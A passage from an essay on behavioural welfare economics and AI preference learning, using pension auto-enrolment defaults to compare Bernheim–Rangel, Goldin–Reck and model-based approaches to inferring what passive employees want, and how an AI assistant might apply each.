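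Bernheim and Rangel accept this. They treat choices as a guide to welfare "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". The impossibility theorem does not apply to their approach because they do not look for a reward function behind behaviour. A helper who adopts their criterion gives up on learning why the woman chooses as she does.

Another drawback is that more evidence can only remove rankings. A single odd choice, made in a hurry or under pressure from a salesman, is enough to leave two options permanently unranked. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst exclude some situations, such as ones that confuse or manipulate people. If an employer could show that the opt-in form confused its staff, only their choices under automatic enrolment would count, and enrolling would rank as better for everyone who follows the default. Staying out would rank as better for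 the same people if the opt-out form had confused them instead.

The same difficulty arises when someone plans one thing the day before and does another on the day. Some people would exclude the later choice as a lapse of self-control, while others would exclude the earlier one because the person was then too far from the experience to appreciate it. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone cannot settle this, so whoever excludes a choice is making a normative assumption.

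In many settings an analyst may not need to exclude much. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* applied two criteria of this general kind to standard laboratory and field data and found that they usually left little doubt about which option to select. Pension defaults are a harder case, because the criterion leaves more than a third of employees at Madrian and Shea's firm without a ranking.

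### Learning from people who ignore the default

Goldin and Reck use the employees who do not follow the default to learn about those who do. Suppose a firm randomly assigns new employees to an opt-in rule or to automatic enrolment, and 50 per cent enrol under the first and 90 per cent under the second. A softmax learner with β = 1 that ignored the default would infer from the opt-in group that enrolling and staying out are equally good, and from the automatic-enrolment group that enrolling is better by log 9, or about 2.2.

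Each employee sees only one form, so the firm cannot tell whether a person who did nothing was following the default. It can identify those who acted against it. Half of the first group enrolled when the default was to stay out, and a tenth of the second group left when the default was to stay in. If these people would have made the same choice under either form, then 50 per cent of employees always enrol, 10 per cent never do, and the other 40 per cent follow the default.

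The firm can now say that 50 out of every 60 consistent choosers (83 per cent) want to enrol. Across the whole workforce, the share is between 50 per cent, if none of the followers want to enrol, and 90 per cent, if they all do.

These figures depend on four assumptions:

1. The default does not change what people want. This could fail if employees took it as advice from their employer. Goldin and Reck doubt that they did at the firm in question, because employees whom it had not enrolled automatically did not move towards the 3 per cent rate that it set for others.
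2. The rule an employee faces is unrelated to what she would choose under either rule. Random assignment guarantees this. The real firm switched on a particular date, so the assumption there is that people hired before and after it were alike, and their recorded characteristics were similar.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both rules wants that option.
4. Nobody is contrary, enrolling only when she has to opt in and leaving only when the firm has enrolled her.

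Without the fourth assumption, the firm knows much less. Up to 10 per cent of employees could be contrary. If 10 per cent are, then 40 per cent always enrol, nobody always stays out, and 50 per cent follow the default. The share who want to enrol could therefore be anywhere from 83 to 100 per cent among consistent choosers, and from 40 to 100 per cent across the whole workforce.

The third assumption is the most doubtful for someone who wants to learn values. An employee may stay out of the pension under both rules because she gives too much weight to money now. Goldin and Reck's method would count her as not wanting a pension. They acknowledge that it can correct only for mistakes caused by the default.

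If a learner accepts all four assumptions, it should give some choices much more weight than others. An employee who acted against the default wants what she chose. One who stayed in the plan after automatic enrolment had a 56 per cent chance (50 in 90) of enrolling if she had needed to opt in. One who ignored the opt-in form had only a 20 per cent chance (10 in 50) of opting out of automatic enrolment.

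To narrow the range for the followers, the learner needs to know how they differ from the consistent choosers. At the firm Madrian and Shea studied, 63.2 per cent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 per cent of those wanted to enrol. Employees who earned more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those who earned less than $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the better-paid were about 41 points more likely to want the pension. The followers therefore came disproportionately from groups that were less likely to want it. Goldin and Reck matched followers with consistent colleagues of the same pay, age, sex and race, and estimated that 70.9 per cent of followers wanted to enrol.

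Another result suggests that these inferred preferences reflect real differences between groups. Members of the groups that wanted the pension least also left most often within two years, which would have lost them the employer's contributions. That is a good reason not to enrol, although the pattern could also arise because younger and poorer employees are more prone to favour the present.

An employer can learn about some of the followers by making it easier to choose. Suppose it gives a random half of employees a much simpler form. With this form, 60 per cent enrol when they have to opt in, and 80 per cent stay enrolled when they have to opt out. The share of consistent choosers rises from 60 to 80 per cent. Of the 20 per cent who have stopped following the default, half enrol and half stay out, so a smaller share of them want a pension than of the original consistent choosers. This inference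 assumes that the simpler form makes people more likely to act on their preferences without changing those preferences. The employer still learns nothing about what the remaining 20 per cent want, because they follow the default with either form.

### Reading choices through a model

Other economists argue that an analyst needs a model of how a person decides before interpreting her choices. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that she has one underlying preference, which a mental process distorts differently in different circumstances. They show how to recover that preference when the process is either making small errors in assessing the options or satisficing (settling for an option that is good enough). Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, compare approaches with and without a model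 and argue for using one, though they also discuss the problems this creates.

The models can be quite simple. In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay study a person who picks the best of the options she considers, which may not be all the options she has. Goldin and Reck apply the idea to pensions. An active employee considers both enrolling and staying out, while a passive one considers only the default. Anyone who acts against the default must then have considered both options and preferred the one she took. The third and fourth assumptions follow from this model, so Goldin and Reck's method still draws on modelling, in that it relies on what many different models have in common.

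We can't infer what a passive employee wants from the attention model alone, since she never compared the options. We can infer more from a second model, in which acting against the default takes effort and an employee does so only if the benefit outweighs the effort. Let Δ be how much better enrolling is for her than staying out, and let γ be the benefit needed to justify the effort. She always enrols if Δ is above γ, never enrols if Δ is below −γ, and otherwise follows the default.

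Suppose also that γ is the same for everyone and that Δ has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In the example, 50 per cent of employees have Δ above γ, so γ equals μ. Another 10 per cent have Δ below −γ. In a normal distribution, the lowest 10 per cent lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so μ + γ = 1.28σ. Both μ and γ are therefore 0.64σ, and Δ is positive for 74 per cent of employees. These include the 50 per cent who always enrol, so the other 24 per cent are among the 40 per cent who follow the default. Under these assumptions, 60 per cent of followers want a pension, whereas Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does not rank the two options for any of them.

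Goldin and Reck fitted a similar model to the real firm's data, with separate values for employees of different pay, age, sex and race. The table compares the result with their other estimates.

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Followers who want to enrol | All employees who want to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 49.1 to 85.9% |
| They want the same as consistent choosers | 77.7% | 77.7% |
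| They want the same as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They follow the default because they have little at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

All the point estimates put the share of people who want to enrol above one half. But the estimated share of followers who do not want to enrol doubles between the second row and the last, and the enrolment figures are consistent with both estimates.

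A model of how a person decides can also contradict Bernheim and Rangel's criterion outright. Suppose a woman stays out of the pension under both defaults. If only those choices count as evidence, the criterion implies that staying out is better for her. But suppose that giving up 100 of pay would add 150 to her pension, with her employer's contribution. When she thinks about a future year's pay, she values this addition at 120, so she would give up the 100. When the pay is due today, she multiplies every later benefit by 0.6, so the addition seems worth only 72 and she keeps her pay. An analyst who regards the 0.6 as an error will conclude that she wants to enrol.

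Bernheim and Rangel could reply that the evidence was incomplete. If we also ask her today about contributions that start next year, she will agree to them. Once that choice counts, their criterion no longer ranks staying out above enrolling, but it does not rank enrolling higher either. The model ranks enrolling higher only because the analyst has decided that the 0.6 is a mistake rather than part of what she wants. Goldin and Reck mention that economists can judge welfare from either the short-term or the long-term point of view. The model describes both but does not determine which to use.

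Experiments can provide evidence about which decision processes produce a default's effect. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50 per cent match on their savings would have. Further tests led the researchers to attribute the effect largely to present bias and the mental effort of thinking through different ways to save.

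Two models can explain the same inertia but have very different implications. Earlier studies estimated that opting out would have to cost employees the equivalent of thousands of dollars to explain why so few do it. It is hard to believe that anyone dislikes a form that much, so those estimates suggest that people are making an expensive mistake. Choukhmane estimates a cost of about $250. In his model, employees who do not contribute now can make up for it by contributing more later, so they lose little by leaving the form alone. Even with this detailed model of the employee, his assessment of automatic enrolment depends on the policymaker's values. He concludes that it improves welfare if the policymaker is paternalistic or strongly favours redistribution.

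Bernheim (2009), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, objects that such models involve assumptions about people's underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify. The two estimates of the cost of opting out show why this worry is serious. But without a model, the learner has nothing to offer the people whom the default affects most.

### Is there a preference to find?

Goldin and Reck assume that everyone strictly prefers either enrolling or staying out, including people whose choice depends on the form. They allow that a reader may instead think these people have no preference worth respecting. In that case, the analysis covers only people who make the same choice whichever form they see.

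In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object more broadly to designing AI systems around people's preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a learner that records only the preferences misses those reasons and values. An employee may care about both security in old age and what she can give her children now. When the form arrives, she has to work out what these values imply for her pension. She might decide differently if the form opened with a picture of retirement than if it opened with her next payslip.

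The two values do compete for the same money. *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* studied the introduction of automatic enrolment at about 160,000 small British employers. Each additional month of enrolment raised the average enrolled employee's pension savings by £33 to £39, but also raised unsecured debt, such as personal loans and overdrafts, by £7. Some people were in effect borrowing to save. They may have wanted the pension enough to borrow for it, or may never have weighed the pension against the debt.

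Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some values may have no common scale. If nothing determines how much help for her children the employee would give up for a more secure old age, her preferences are incomplete, so enrolling is neither better nor worse for her than staying out, nor equally good. A small bonus for enrolling would persuade someone who was indifferent, but might not persuade someone with incomplete preferences. An employer could not easily tell the two apart from enrolment figures, because an employee who dislikes paperwork might also ignore a small bonus. The employer would have to make both answers equally easy, for instance by asking her in person, and see whether her answer still changed with the wording and whether a small bonus led her to enrol whatever the wording.

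They therefore propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant, just as we expect a good doctor or accountant to meet the standards of their profession. Their paper covers many topics, and they say its arguments are relatively brief and don't decisively prove any one thesis.

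Someone who wants to keep the concept of preferences can accept much of this. Goldin and Reck define a person's preferences by how well each option furthers her objectives, whatever those are, rather than by what she chooses. Her deeper values therefore determine her preferences. If she cares about security and can spare the money, she prefers to enrol even if she has never opened the form. A learner with a complete account of her values would still have to either enrol her or leave her out, so it would need to determine which option serves those values better overall, as would a good assistant.

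Preferences also don't have to be complete. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion leaves some pairs unranked, and Lazzati and Metelli give a method for choosing cautiously among several possible reward functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest partial rankings, and utilities expressed as ranges instead of single numbers.

This reply works well for an employee who knows what matters to her but hasn't thought about pensions. It is much weaker if her objectives conflict and nothing about her settles how to trade one against the other. There is then no fact about how well enrolling furthers her objectives overall, and a learner that reports a single number has supplied the missing trade-off itself. Such a person has no existing preference for the default to distort, but the default may help to create one.

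### What to do with the 40 per cent

Suppose an AI assistant handles pension forms for the firm in the example, where 40 per cent of employees would follow either default.

A system that adopted Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would treat an unanswered pension form as evidence for neither option. If a person always kept the default, her choices would give the system no reason to move her into the pension or out of it. It could leave her where the default put her, or decide on other grounds, such as cost. It could act with more confidence only if it had a justification for excluding either the opt-in or the opt-out form from the evidence.

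With Goldin and Reck's method, the assistant would use the choices of consistent colleagues who resemble a follower to estimate the probability that she wants a pension. If followers want the same as consistent choosers, enrolling all 40 would suit about 33 of them and go against the wishes of 7. If they follow the default because they have little at stake, enrolling them would suit 24 and not the other 16. Enrolling suits the majority in both cases, but the assistant should also consider how much each person stands to lose, because a few employees with expensive debts could lose more than all the others gain.

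An assistant that used a model would try to find out why a follower had not filled in the form. If the effort put her off, the assistant could reduce it to a single question. A mistake about her preferences would also matter less, because in that model every follower has less at stake than the cost of acting, which Choukhmane puts at about $250. If she never considered the alternative, the loss could be far larger, and the assistant should make sure she sees the alternative. If she favours the present, it could offer her contributions that start next year, but only if it had already decided that her long-term preferences should take priority.

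Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach would have the assistant behave like a good adviser. It would tell her how much her employer contributes, warn her that she may lose those contributions if she leaves early, and ask about her debts and plans. The employees and the firm would agree on a default for people who never reply, so the assistant would not have to infer one. The assistant could also show her what she would have done under the other form and ask which choice she stands by, as in the experiments where people revised conflicting choices. But it would treat her answer as a decision she is making now, which might differ from what she would have said before anyone asked.
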